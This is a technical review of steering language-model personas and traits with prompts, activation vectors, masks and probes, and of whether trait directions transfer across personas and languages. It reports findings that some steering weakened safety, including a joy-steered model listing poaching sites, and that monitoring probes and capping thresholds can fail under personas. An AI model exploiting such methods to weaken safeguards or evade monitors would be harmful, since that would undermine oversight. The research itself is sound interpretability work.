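Suppose an output has three connections with weights 0.5, 2 and −1, and each connection's score is the absolute value of its weight times its average input size. If the average input sizes on pirate text are 4, 0.2 and 1.5, the scores are 2, 0.4 and 1.5. Keeping the two highest-scoring connections removes the second, even though it has the largest weight. If the sizes on banker text are 0.5, 3 and 1, the scores are 0.25, 6 and 1, and the first connection is removed. The same weights therefore contain a different subnetwork for each persona, and switching persona means changing which connections are masked out.

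The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, since updated to cover this masking method) describes it as multiplying weights by zero or one, whereas a persona vector is added to activations. Finding a mask takes a few hundred examples per persona and no training. But the mask removes up to 60% of the connections in each layer, and the textbook warns that this could damage fluency, factual recall or reasoning in ways that coarse benchmarks miss.

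The basic score doesn't compare personas, so a connection that matters for all English text will score highly for both a pirate persona and a banker persona. A connection that carries nautical vocabulary will score highly for the pirate whether or not it affects the pirate's character. To show that a mask isolates the pirate persona, one could compare it with masks of the same size made from ordinary text about ships, then test it on questions unrelated to the sea.

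### Whether these are the same units

Heads, neurons, sparse features and subnetworks could be parts of one mechanism. A sparse feature can combine the output of many heads and neurons, and a mask changes which of them have an effect. But each method chooses its units by a different criterion, so a feature isn't simply a larger neuron, nor is a subnetwork a collection of features. The head score measures a contribution to a difference of means, IRIS counts how often a neuron is active, and an autoencoder is trained to rebuild activations without reference to personas.

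Researchers could test directly for a connection between the style heads and the immersion feature in Llama 3.1 8B, where the heads are in layer 14 and the feature was found at layer 15. *Many Are My Names* suggests that the feature emerges before layer 15. If the heads produce the feature, setting their outputs to zero should weaken it during role-play, and restoring only the feature should bring back some of the immersed style. Neither study runs this test. If the style returned without the heads, they would be one source of the persona's style rather than the place where it is stored.

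## Prompts and activation steering compared on the same traits

Anyone can ask a chat model to be more extraverted, but steering requires access to the model's activations, so it is worth using only if it works better than a prompt or does something a prompt can't. Two studies tried both methods on the Big Five and reached opposite conclusions. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, found prompts more effective overall, while Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, found steering vectors more effective in 11 of 14 models. The studies used different prompts and built their vectors differently, which probably explains much of the disagreement. In the second study, combining a prompt with a vector worked better than either alone.

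### What a fair comparison holds constant

Researchers should test the prompt and the steering vector on the same model, trait and questions, with the same judge. The replies should also be equally coherent. Suppose a vector brings out extraversion in 90% of replies and a prompt does so in 80%, but many of the steered replies are garbled. If the vector were weakened until its replies were as coherent as the prompted ones, its rate might fall below the prompt's. Researchers can also match the methods on trait expression and compare their coherence.

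Steering can score higher than prompting just because it was tuned more. A researcher who tries a steering vector at 30 layers and 20 strengths can report the best of 600 results. Even if all 600 settings worked equally well, the best score would be above average by luck, an advantage a single fixed prompt doesn't have. A fair test would put similar effort into wording the prompt, and would choose the settings on one set of questions and report results on another.

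### The cost in coherence

Banayeeanzade and colleagues built a benchmark called PsySET, which covers emotions and the Big Five, and ran more than 15,000 configurations of methods and settings across four chat models (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B). The simplest prompt told the model to pretend to be a person experiencing, for example, anger. A few-shot prompt added five statements typical of an angry person, and a descriptive prompt merged such statements into a paragraph. For steering, the researchers scaled each vector to length 1, multiplied it by a strength and added it at every token. They also trained the models with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate examples, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches it to prefer one reply over another.

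The results for emotions show the trade-off clearly, although emotions are not traits. The table gives some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B. An LLM judge decided whether each free-form reply expressed the intended emotion and scored the text from 1 to 5. In the multiple-choice test, the model picked the emotion that best described its own state.

| Method | Intended emotion, free-form | Intended emotion, multiple choice | Fluency | Coherence |
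|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Simple prompt | 74.6% | 100% | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Few-shot prompt, high intensity | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Vector at layers 16–17, strength 3 | 50.3% | 85.7% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Vector at layers 16–17, strength 5 | 74.5% | 98.6% | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Vector at all layers, strength 0.8 | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
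| DPO | 57.8% | 34.0% | 4.5 | 3.8 |

The simple prompt and the vector at strength 5 produced the intended emotion equally often, but the text was more coherent with the prompt (4.6) than with the vector (3.9). In Llama 3.1 70B, a simple prompt and a vector each produced the intended emotion 74.6% of the time, and a stricter judge rated coherence at 4.1 with the prompt and 2.8 with the vector. Steering every layer of the 8B model produced the intended emotion more often than any prompt did, but the text was barely coherent.

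Strong prompts also reduce coherence. In Gemma 3 4B, the few-shot prompt for intense emotion reached 93.9% but lowered coherence from 4.4 to 2.3. The best steering vector in the same model reached 65.8%, with coherence of 1.7. Furious replies are naturally somewhat disordered, so part of this loss may come from the emotion rather than the method.

The five human raters were the researchers themselves, and each compared 200 pairs of replies. Like the LLM judge, they ranked few-shot prompting first and the vector at layers 16–17 second, but by smaller margins.

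Banayeeanzade and colleagues conclude that vectors control intensity more smoothly than prompts do. With their main few-shot prompt, going from "very little" to "very intense" emotion raised the share of replies with the intended emotion only from 76.6% to 86.9%. With another prompt, an instruction to simulate the language and tone of someone with that feeling, the share rose from 24.4% to 86.1%. This suggests that prompts can produce mild expression if the wording is right, although the control was uneven, with almost all of the rise in the first two of four steps. The percentages also measure intensity only indirectly, since a reply counts as angry whether it is irritated or enraged.

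### Big Five results on three tests

Banayeeanzade and colleagues measured the Big Five with three tests. The first was a questionnaire. In the second, the model gave one-sentence answers to everyday situations, and an LLM judge scored them from 1 to 5. In the third, the model wrote essays, and a classifier estimated the writer's traits. The essay results are weak evidence because the classifier was right on only 60.8% of human essays it had not seen, while guessing between two labels would be right about 50% of the time.

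Prompts did best on the questionnaire and generally did best on the everyday situations, where vectors at a few middle layers came second. On extraversion, however, these vectors matched or beat the best prompt on situations and essays. Few-shot prompting gave the widest gap between high and low extraversion, but nearly all the high-extraversion replies scored 5 out of 5, so the prompt produced little variation in degree.

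Agreeableness was difficult to control with steering vectors. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that steering made the tone warmer but did not consistently produce the commitments to other people that count as agreeable. In one example, a user asks what to do about a teammate who isn't doing his share of a group project. The model recommends addressing his behaviour respectfully when steered towards high agreeableness. When steered towards low agreeableness, it recommends a private conversation about the behaviour's impact, which is almost the same reply it gives without steering.

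Chat models' default traits also limit these comparisons. Chat training tends to make models agreeable and emotionally stable, which leaves little room to raise agreeableness or lower neuroticism. If two methods both reach the limit of the scale, they cannot be ranked. There is more room to move a trait in the opposite direction, but training may make that change harder. On the everyday situations, even strong prompts had limited success in changing neuroticism and agreeableness, which Banayeeanzade and colleagues attribute to this training. A fair summary reports each direction separately, along with the unsteered score.

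### Side effects of emotions and traits

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also ran steered versions of Llama 3.1 8B on TrustLLM, a set of tests covering truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics. Models steered toward emotions corrected false statements in the user's question less often. Steering toward anger made the model's language more toxic but also made it slightly better at protecting private information, perhaps because it gave shorter answers and refused more often.

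More surprisingly, steering toward joy made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests and agree with stereotypes. In one test, the user asked where to find protected species for poaching and added an unrelated rule about wording. The unsteered model and the one steered toward anger refused, while the one steered toward joy cheerfully listed places to find mountain gorillas and sea turtles. Prompting for joy also weakened safety, so the vector's disturbance of the activations is probably not the whole cause.

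The effects of traits depended on the method as well:

- Steering towards agreeableness with a vector increased agreement with stereotypes, while steering towards conscientiousness reduced toxicity.
- Fine-tuning for neuroticism made the model easier to trick into harmful replies.
- Prompting for openness improved privacy awareness, and prompting for extraversion improved performance on unfamiliar kinds of input.

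Some of the measured harm may come from the scoring. In one case, a joyful model tried to correct a misconception about the Berlin Wall, but the automatic evaluator marked the answer wrong because most of it celebrated the Wall's fall. Steered models also added explanations when a question required a plain yes or no, which the scoring script could not grade fairly. Rescoring a sample of the replies by hand would show how much of the harm is real.

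### Searching for the best steering strength

Blas and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on PsySET, suspected that earlier studies had not found the best steering strengths. PsySET's own results show how difficult the search can be. The strengths tested at the best layers were 3–9 in Llama 3.1 70B, 20–40 in Qwen3 4B and 1,000–1,800 in Gemma 3 4B. To put all models and layers on a common scale, Blas and colleagues used half the difference of means as their vector:

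v = (μ_high − μ_low) / 2.

Adding v once shifts an activation by the distance from the midpoint between the two averages to the high-trait average. In the toy model, the high-trait average is (3, 1) and the other average is (1, 2), so v is (1, −0.5). Adding v to the midpoint, (2, 1.5), gives (3, 1).

For each trait, the researchers had a language model write 500 first-person statements that express it, such as "I like to see the best in others" for agreeableness, and 500 that express its opposite. They collected activations from these in two ways. They made "statement" vectors by using each statement as the model's own answer to "Tell me about yourself", and "yes/no" vectors by asking the model whether the statement described it and supplying the answer. They also fitted four kinds of linear probe to the yes/no activations.

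They then searched every layer of 14 chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. At each layer, they added the vector to every token of the reply and raised α in whole steps. They stopped when average fluency fell below 95% of its unsteered value, when more than 5% of replies fell below 90% of that value, or when the answers stopped changing. The test used short situations, each followed by a question such as "What would you do?" Replies began with "I would" and were limited to 64 tokens.

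Steering every token worked better than steering every second, third or fourth one, and the middle layers generally worked best. The table shows the highest and lowest scores, out of 5, that the statement vectors reached in these searches. It leaves out Gemma 3 1B, where steering worked only for raising agreeableness.

| Trait | Raised: average of 13 models (range) | Lowered: average of 13 models (range) | Llama 3.1 8B: raised / lowered | Gemma 3 27B: raised / lowered |
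|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.9 (4.7–5.0) | 1.9 (1.3–3.2) | 5.0 / 1.7 | 4.9 / 3.2 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.9 (4.5–5.0) | 1.6 (1.0–2.5) | 5.0 / 1.2 | 4.8 / 2.5 |
| Extraversion | 4.8 (3.6–5.0) | 1.6 (1.0–2.3) | 5.0 / 1.1 | 4.8 / 2.3 |
| Agreeableness | 4.6 (4.0–4.9) | 1.4 (1.0–2.0) | 4.7 / 1.1 | 4.6 / 2.0 |
| Neuroticism | 4.3 (3.1–4.9) | 1.2 (1.0–1.6) | 4.6 / 1.2 | 3.1 / 1.2 |

Neuroticism was the hardest trait to raise and openness the hardest to lower. Neuroticism started low and had plenty of room to rise, so its lower scores are not a ceiling effect.

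These scores are probably too high, because they come from a classifier that Blas and colleagues trained on the same statements they used to build the vectors. A vector that makes replies sound like those statements will score well on it. They acknowledge this bias and used GPT-5.1 to judge the final comparison. On average over the 13 models, the gap between raised and lowered traits was 3.2 points with the classifier and 2.6 with GPT-5.1.

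The fluency limit can also let through text that makes little sense, because it relies on a classifier that learned to recognise grammatical sentences. In a demonstration, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B for an essay about *Finding Nemo* and steered part of it towards sadism. The steered text was mostly fluent, but it wrongly described Marlin, Nemo's anxious father, as a sadist who enjoys his son's suffering.

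Within the fluency limit, the target trait's score changed fairly gradually with steering strength. Blas and colleagues tested ten evenly spaced strengths between zero and the best setting for each trait and direction. In 89% of cases, a straight line accounted for at least 85% of the variation in the target trait's score. Other traits changed too, and more than half of their scores also followed a roughly straight line. They summarise these side effects with correlations, which measure how consistently another trait moved but not how far.

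### Vectors against a fixed prompt

The prompts came from Personality Prompting, a method that Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has one fixed description for each trait and direction. The one for high extraversion begins "You are a very friendly and gregarious person who loves to be around others". For each model, Blas and colleagues calculated

score = average over the five traits of (raised + 6 − lowered),

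where "raised" and "lowered" are GPT-5.1's average ratings when they steered towards and away from the trait. A method with no effect scores 6, and a perfect one scores 10.

| Models | Statement vector | Fixed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B / 12B / 27B | 7.9 / 8.7 / 7.5 | 8.7 / 8.3 / 9.0 |
| Llama 3 1B / 3B / 8B | 8.5 / 8.6 / 9.1 | 7.5 / 8.3 / 8.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B / 32B | 7.8 / 8.5 | 7.1 / 7.3 |
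| Qwen3 1.7B / 4B / 8B / 14B / 32B | 9.2 / 9.0 / 9.3 / 9.1 / 9.2 | 8.1 / 8.6 / 8.5 / 8.6 / 8.7 |

The vectors outperformed the prompts in every model except three of the four Gemma models. The paper reports gains of 3.6–16.4%, but these percentages understate the difference because the scale effectively starts at 6. In Olmo 32B, where the gain was 16.4%, the vector produced a 2.5-point gap between raised and lowered traits, almost twice the prompt's 1.3.

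Combining the prompt and the vector beat either method alone in 13 of the 14 models. The combination scored 9.6 in Qwen3 1.7B. In Gemma 3 27B, where the vector alone did poorly, the combination scored about 9.5, based on the reported percentages, compared with 9.0 for the prompt alone. Each method therefore seems to add to the other's effect, at least in one-sentence replies. The comparison doesn't show how much the combination reduces coherence in longer text.

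### Why the two studies disagree

Blas and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their wider search and common scale. This does not fully explain it, because the PsySET researchers also used steering strengths above 1,000 where a model needed them and increased the strength until text quality suffered.

The choice of vector may matter more. PsySET built its personality vectors from yes-or-no answers to statements. In the later study's searches, the statement vectors had the strongest effect on replies in 89.5% of comparisons, and the yes/no difference-of-means vectors in 1.2%. The classifier's bias exaggerates this gap, but the statement vectors also did better on the questionnaire, which didn't use the classifier (47.3% against 28.6%, with a tie counted as a win for each tied vector).

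The results for conscientiousness in Qwen3 1.7B show that a poor vector can fail even after a wide search. The classifier gave the unsteered model a score of 3.7.

| Method | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 4.7 | about 3.6 |
| Yes/no vector | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Statement vector | 5.0 | 1.4 |

With the same search, the statement vector was better than the prompt at raising conscientiousness, and the yes/no vector was worse. Both vectors were better than the prompt at lowering it.

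The prompts also differed. PsySET's best prompts generally included example statements, but Blas and colleagues tested only the fixed descriptions, some of which are poor. The one for low openness repeatedly describes a person who avoids attention and stays in the background, which is closer to introversion. Blas and colleagues searched many layers and strengths for each vector but didn't try to improve the prompts. They also appear to have chosen the vector settings on the same situations they used for the final comparison.

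The form of the reply may also have helped the steering vectors. In PsySET, the model often gives the user advice that starts with "You should", so its own personality shows only indirectly. Replies that start with "I would" have the model describe its own behavior, much like the first-person statements used to build the vectors.

The results conflict less than the main findings suggest. Even in PsySET, vectors matched or beat prompts for extraversion in everyday situations, and in the later study, prompts still outperformed vectors in Gemma 3 4B, which both studies used. *PERSONA* also found that vectors slightly outperformed a full trait description. However, Blas and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark from Wu and colleagues, as evidence that prompting outperforms activation steering for concepts in general.

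The evidence indicates that a well-built steering vector can make a model express a trait more strongly than a standard prompt does in short first-person replies. It is not yet clear whether a vector can also beat a carefully written prompt when the replies are equally coherent. Researchers could test this by comparing the statement vectors with few-shot prompts on new situations, using one judge to score both trait expression and coherence.

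### Adding, removing and placing a direction

*The Steerable Self* (ICML 2026) also tried steering by removing the trait direction. Neither this nor steering with probe weights reliably changed behaviour, although the effects of both peaked at the same layers as those of adding the difference of means.

One possible reason removal fails is that it can only bring an activation's projection onto the trait direction to zero. In the toy model, the trait-absent average already has a projection of zero, so removal can't push an activation past that average towards the opposite trait, while adding a negative multiple of the direction can.

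Probes fail less consistently across studies. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that probes and the difference of means performed almost equally well for emotions (74.5% against 74.6% in Llama 3.1 8B). In the study by Blas and colleagues, the probes did clearly worse than the statement vectors, but the two came from different activations. The yes/no difference of means, which used the same activations as the probes, did about as well as the better probes. Researchers usually penalise large probe weights to avoid overfitting, and a strong penalty brings the probe's direction close to the difference of means. The results may therefore depend on how each study fitted its probes.

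Steering also requires choosing which layers to steer. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues tried to automate this choice in *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025, published at EACL 2026). For each trait, they combined the directions from several layers into one vector. They then steered at two layers, one chosen in advance and one chosen for each prompt, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. To find these layers, they added a small amount of the vector and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. They also limited the steering strength to keep average fluency at or above 3.5 out of 5.

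This procedure finds layers where the vector has a large effect, but that effect may not be on personality. A layer that is sensitive to any disturbance would also score well, and testing a random vector of the same length would reveal such layers. Combining directions across layers is also risky because Izawa and colleagues found that a trait's direction can change sharply at one layer.

Bhandari and colleagues compared replies without steering, with positive steering and with negative steering. This comparison can show that steering changed a trait, but not whether it works better than prompting. Prompting scores from earlier papers can't settle that either, because those papers used different questions and judges.

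### What each method requires

Prompts work better when a persona depends on facts. A prompt can state that a nurse has worked nights for twelve years and has a daughter called Ana. A trait vector is an average over many replies, so details that vary from reply to reply mostly cancel out. Steering also doesn't specify whose trait it is, which may be why the sadism vector changed Marlin's character as well as the tone of the essay. When Lu and colleagues steered Qwen away from the Assistant, it invented a birthplace in São Paulo, but the vector gave them no way to choose the city. A developer could therefore put the nurse's biography in the prompt and use a vector to adjust how anxious she is.

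The practical requirements also differ. Prompts work through any chat interface, while vectors require access to activations, which companies that offer models only through an interface usually don't provide. Vectors need little data (about 100 examples per class were enough for good emotion vectors in PsySET), but finding the right layer and strength takes more work and has to be repeated for each model. A vector takes up no space in the context, while the fixed personality descriptions take roughly 50 to 130 words each, and few-shot examples add more. Fine-tuning needs no extra context either, but requires training for each trait.

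Vectors also make it easy to change traits within a reply, as in the *Finding Nemo* essay. A prompt can ask for a different tone in each paragraph, so Blas and colleagues overstate the difference when they call such changes impossible with prompts. But a vector lets a program make the change at an exact token without telling the model in advance.

It is less clear which method better resists later instructions. Banayeeanzade and colleagues cite earlier findings that models become more sensitive to context during a conversation, which could weaken a persona set by an opening prompt. A vector might hold up better because it is added to every new token at the same strength. But a character description in the prompt overrode Frising and Balcells' steering of a single token, and the model can still read a user's request to change personality while the vector is active. Both comparison studies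 tested only single replies. A direct test would set the same trait by prompt and by vector, then have the user ask for the opposite several turns later.

The table ranks the methods only roughly, because the two studies used different scales and the figures for fine-tuning come mainly from emotions.

| Method | Trait strength | Coherence | Gradation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Moderate | Almost unchanged | Depends on the wording | One sentence of context |
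| Prompt with a description or examples | High | Small loss in some models, large in others | Often jumps to an extreme | More context and some work on wording |
| Vector at one or two middle layers | High in short replies if built from first-person statements | Lower than a prompt's at equal emotional expression | Fairly smooth | Access to activations and a search for each model and trait |
| Vector at all layers | Can exceed prompts | Poor at high strength | Useful range is narrow | Access to activations and careful tuning |
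| Prompt and vector together | Highest in 13 of 14 models | Untested in long replies | Untested | The costs of both methods |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Moderate to high, but uneven across traits and tests | Small loss | Fairly smooth, through the number of training steps | Examples and training for each trait |
| DPO | Generally lowest | Falls with more training | Unpredictable | Paired examples and training for each trait |

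## Whether trait directions hold when persona, language or task changes

Anyone who combines a persona prompt with a trait vector assumes that the vector still represents the same trait after the prompt changes the character. Researchers usually build vectors and probes from the default Assistant's replies to short English questions, then use them elsewhere. The directions keep some of their effect under other personas, in other languages and on other tasks, but how much they keep varies widely. The angle between the original direction and one built in the new setting isn't enough to determine how much effect is lost, and a probe's cut-off can fail even where its direction still works.

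### The same trait in another character

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (ICML 2026) tests whether trait directions hold when the persona changes. The researchers built trait vectors from the default Assistant, then rebuilt them while prompting the model to play other personas. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness depended materially on the persona, in a way that was consistent across traits and personas. These differences corresponded to differences in steered behaviour and probe performance, so they are unlikely to be noise from rebuilding the vectors. The researchers infer that probes and vectors may degrade as a model moves away from the Assistant, which is where monitoring matters most.

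The toy model shows two ways this can happen. Here its trait-present average, (3, 1), represents the Assistant's assertive replies, and its trait-absent average, (1, 2), represents the unassertive ones. The trait vector is again (2, −1) and the halfway cut-off is 1.12. If a pirate persona adds (2, 0) to every activation, unassertive pirate replies average (3, 2) and project to 1.79, so the probe wrongly labels them assertive. Assertive pirate replies project to 4.02, so the probe still ranks the two kinds correctly, and a new cut-off would be enough to correct the labels.

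Suppose instead that assertive pirate replies average (4, 3) and unassertive ones average (3, 1). Both averages project to 2.24, so no cut-off can separate them. The trait's direction has turned by 90 degrees, and the probe needs new weights.

### One preference direction across seven personas

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found more continuity. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B repeatedly choose which of two tasks to complete. From choices among 6,000 tasks, they calculated a utility for each task, which is higher the more the model favours it. They fitted a linear probe to predict these utilities from the activation at the end of the task prompt. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. On topics left out of the fitting, the correlations were 0.83 and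 0.87.

The probe also tracked preferences that a prompt had changed. In one test, the researchers changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography so that the character either loved or disliked a subject. Out of 50 tasks, the task about that subject had the largest change in probe score in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

To test transfer, they had Gemma choose tasks as six other characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist, and applied the Assistant's probe to the activations. The probe predicted all six characters' choices better than the Assistant's own utilities did, which it should not do if it merely recovered the Assistant's tastes. For example, the sadist's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's utilities and at +0.24 with the probe's predictions. When probes were trained on one of the seven personas and tested on another, they also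 predicted choices better than the training persona's utilities did in all 42 pairings.

The Assistant's direction could also control the other characters' choices. The researchers added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. Going from the strongest negative setting to the strongest positive raised the first task's share of choices from about 5% to 95%, averaged over the six characters.

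These results are consistent with persona-dependent trait vectors because the probe transferred only partially between personas. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in the sadist's utilities. Across pairs of non-Assistant personas, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.43 with the preferences of the persona being tested and at 0.67 with those of the persona it was trained on. The probe therefore still reflected much of the original persona's preferences. The ICML abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* calls the representation "largely shared across personas", but the revised paper's narrower claim that some preference information transfers describes these numbers better.

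The tests also can't detect a shift that affects every activation equally, like the one in the first pirate example, because correlation compares tasks with each other and the steering added to one task what it subtracted from the other. So a monitor with a fixed cut-off could fail under a persona even if both tests succeed for that persona.

Probes can point in different directions and still give the same readings, so the average cosine similarity of only 0.09 between the seven personas' probes doesn't rule out transfer. For example, if every activation consisted of two equal numbers, probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) would always agree, although their cosine similarity is zero. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) also finds that cosine similarity can miss structure that a fitted linear projection detects. Probes that give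 the same readings may still have different effects when used for steering, because adding (1, 0) changes the first number in the example, while adding (0, 1) changes the second.

The effect of steering also depended on the persona. In open-ended replies, the Assistant's preference vector raised a judge's rating of the sadist's evilness from 3.1 to 4.9, but left the Assistant's at around 1, the bottom of the scale. Steering with the vector could change choices in Gemma but had almost no effect on them in Qwen, even though the probe was slightly more accurate in Qwen. Removing the direction from Gemma left 98–99% of its choices unchanged, so most of those choices don't depend on it.

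Trait directions may be less likely to hold after further training than under a prompt. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist and found almost no transfer between the sadist's probe and the default Assistant's, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the original model's probe beat the baseline for all 11 characters that other researchers had trained into the weights. Both the model and the training differed, so it isn't clear which explains the failure in Qwen. Trait vectors can also sometimes transfer between fine-tuned versions of a model. Zeng and colleagues could not extract a direction for one trait with the standard pipeline, but recovered it by transferring a vector from a related fine-tuned version.

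Training the probe on four personas instead of one raised its average correlation on personas left out of training from 0.49 to 0.71, with the number of training tasks fixed at 2,000.

### Truth and morality from a partisan viewpoint

In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee examined how a persona rearranges concepts inside a model. They told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican and recorded its activations for 9,493 common words. For each persona, they built 33 axes, such as good–bad and soft–hard, each by averaging the differences in activations across ten pairs of opposing terms.

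Without a persona, a word's position between liberal and conservative was unrelated to its position between good and bad (a correlation of 0.02). With a persona, words nearer that persona's end of the political scale also lay nearer "good", with correlations of 0.75 for the liberal persona and 0.79 for the conservative one. Some changes went beyond attitudes to the parties. For example, "collective" aligned with "strong" under the liberal persona (a cosine of 0.35) but was almost unrelated to it under the conservative one.

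The differences between the two personas were similar across eight models (average correlation 0.84). They also resembled the differences between simple word models trained on liberal and on conservative texts (correlation 0.64), which suggests that they reflect how partisans use these words. Their size is less certain, because averaging over all the prompt's tokens after the persona instruction, instead of using only the last one, roughly halved them. The two personas' representations also remained very similar overall.

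The rearrangement affected steering. The researchers steered along one axis, such as soft–hard, and measured how the model's ratings changed on another, such as good–bad. The angles between a persona's own axes predicted these side effects best, with correlations of 0.59 for the liberal persona and 0.74 for the conservative one. The angles between the helpful Assistant's axes predicted them nearly as well, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.64.

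The most direct test of monitoring used probes for truth and morality. The researchers trained the probes without a persona, on uncontroversial claims from Wikipedia articles and on everyday actions such as lying to a supervisor. Each probe took a weighted sum of either the whole activation, eight sparse features, or selected word representations. All three kinds stayed accurate on ordinary statements under both personas, except the sparse-feature truth probe, whose accuracy fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

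The probes' readings on controversial statements depended on the persona. For factual claims that liberals tend to endorse, the full linear probe's median probability of truth was 86% without a persona and 98% with the liberal persona. With the conservative persona, the median was below 50% for all three probes. For moral positions that conservatives tend to endorse, the median probabilities of "acceptable" were 3–21% with the liberal persona and 67–97% with the conservative persona.

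This is a failure if the probe is supposed to check facts, because whether massive fraud occurred in the 2020 US election doesn't depend on who is speaking. But the probe seems to work as a measure of what the current character would endorse. When the model played a conservative, it rarely denied climate change, and the probes still rated many conservative claims untrue. The training data could not separate truth from endorsement, since the Assistant endorses uncontroversial truths and rejects uncontroversial falsehoods, so the probe may have been measuring endorsement from the start.

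In Gemma, Gilg and colleagues' preference probe scored true statements 1.9 standard deviations higher than false ones under the default Assistant persona. When the prompt instead described a compulsive liar who finds accuracy disgusting, true statements scored 1.8 standard deviations lower. The statements were the same in both cases, so the score followed what the character favours.

A model may not keep endorsing a claim it made in character. *When role playing do models believe what they say* reports that role-playing models drop false claims when a user challenges them, whereas models made broadly misaligned by fine-tuning defend theirs about half the time. Challenging the partisan personas in the same way would help show whether the change in a probe's reading accompanies a stable viewpoint or a performance.

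### The Assistant in 31 languages

Changing the language can shift the default Assistant's position in activation space, even without an assigned persona. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris rebuilt the Assistant Axis in 31 languages. This axis runs from the average activation for role-played replies to the average for default replies. They mainly used Qwen3 32B, with translations of 30 roles and 50 questions from Lu and colleagues.

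Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish and averaged 0.743. The axes from two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.969, and those from two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886. Correcting for this noise would raise Swahili's similarity with English only to about 0.41, so noise explains little of the difference between the two languages.

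Similarity was higher for languages with more text on the web, measured by their share of the Common Crawl archive. It averaged 0.846 for the 11 best-represented languages other than English, 0.777 for the middle ten and 0.577 for the nine with the least text. The model took on roles less fully in the last group, where 38% of replies met the standard, compared with 82% in the first. The trend remained when the researchers included the replies that fell short of the standard, so filtering them out doesn't explain it. Translation might explain some of the trend, because GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts without a human check and may be worse at languages with little text.

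Chinese is an exception because it has plenty of text, yet its axis had a cosine of only 0.621 with the English one. The Chinese axis was also the longest of all 31. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese Assistant may include rule-following on politically sensitive topics that the English one lacks, but they did not test this explanation.

Activation capping raises an activation when its projection on the axis falls below a threshold. With the English axis and threshold, the average default activation was above the threshold only in English. It was below the threshold in the other 30 languages, so capping would change the model's ordinary Assistant behaviour in those languages, with the largest changes in the lowest-resource ones.

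Steering transferred much better than the threshold. In nine languages, the researchers combined harmful requests with a prompt that assigned a harmful character. Without steering, the model gave clear and useful help in 51.1% of cases. Steering towards the Assistant lowered this to 22.9%, and steering away raised it to 57.7%. A language's own axis had a slightly stronger effect than the English one, by 2.1 percentage points when steering away from the Assistant. When steering towards it, the only statistically significant difference was 1.8 points.

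Those gaps are small given how much the axes differ in direction, since an average cosine of 0.74 might suggest that the English axis would lose about a quarter of its effect. The shared part of the axes may account for most of the change in behaviour, while the rest reflects how an assistant's reply or a story is phrased in each language.

### From short questions to emails and summaries

A new task can weaken a vector even when the persona and language stay the same. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) used the persona-vector pipeline to build 36 vectors for writing preferences in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. These preferences are mostly stylistic, such as a formal tone or the use of emojis, rather than personality traits. The researchers tested each vector on short questions, such as how to improve one's public speaking,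 and chose the layer and strength that gave the highest trait expression while keeping average coherence at 75 out of 100 or above.

Even on questions of this kind, steering toward some styles barely produced them or made the text incoherent. Bullet points, all-caps emphasis, and formal and informal tones were among the easiest styles to produce in both models, while rhyme, screenplay format and the third person were among the hardest. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for styles that affect the whole text and that models already use often. Rhyme depends on the words at the ends of lines, but steering applies the vector equally at every token.

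They then applied the vectors to 125 summaries and 100 emails. Many styles became much weaker, especially in summaries, where personal touches are less natural. Second-person narration and the use of headings transferred poorly in both models, while tweet style became stronger than it was on the original questions.

Part of the measured loss may come from the scoring and the choice of settings rather than the change of task. One judge scored the short questions from 0 to 100, and another scored the emails and summaries from −2 to 2 with a different prompt. The researchers also chose each vector's settings based on its results on just five questions, which probably inflated the original scores. Scoring both tasks with one judge, and including new short questions, would separate these effects from the effect of the task.

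Subbiah and colleagues also compared ways of combining two vectors on the original kind of question:

- *Orthogonalised*: remove from one vector the part that lies along the other, then add both.
- *Different layers*: add each vector at its own layer.
- *Tuned mean*: multiply each vector by its own best strength, then average them.
- *Equal lengths*: scale the vectors to length 1, average them and multiply by one shared strength.

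The table gives average trait expression, with the change from steering each trait alone in brackets, and coherence. Both are out of 100.

| Method | Expression, Qwen | Coherence, Qwen | Expression, Llama | Coherence, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | 46.8 (−28.5) | 36.8 | 56.5 (−15.7) | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 49.9 (−26.6) | 40.5 | 53.0 (−18.9) | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 45.4 (−29.9) | 47.9 | 52.3 (−19.9) | 65.0 |
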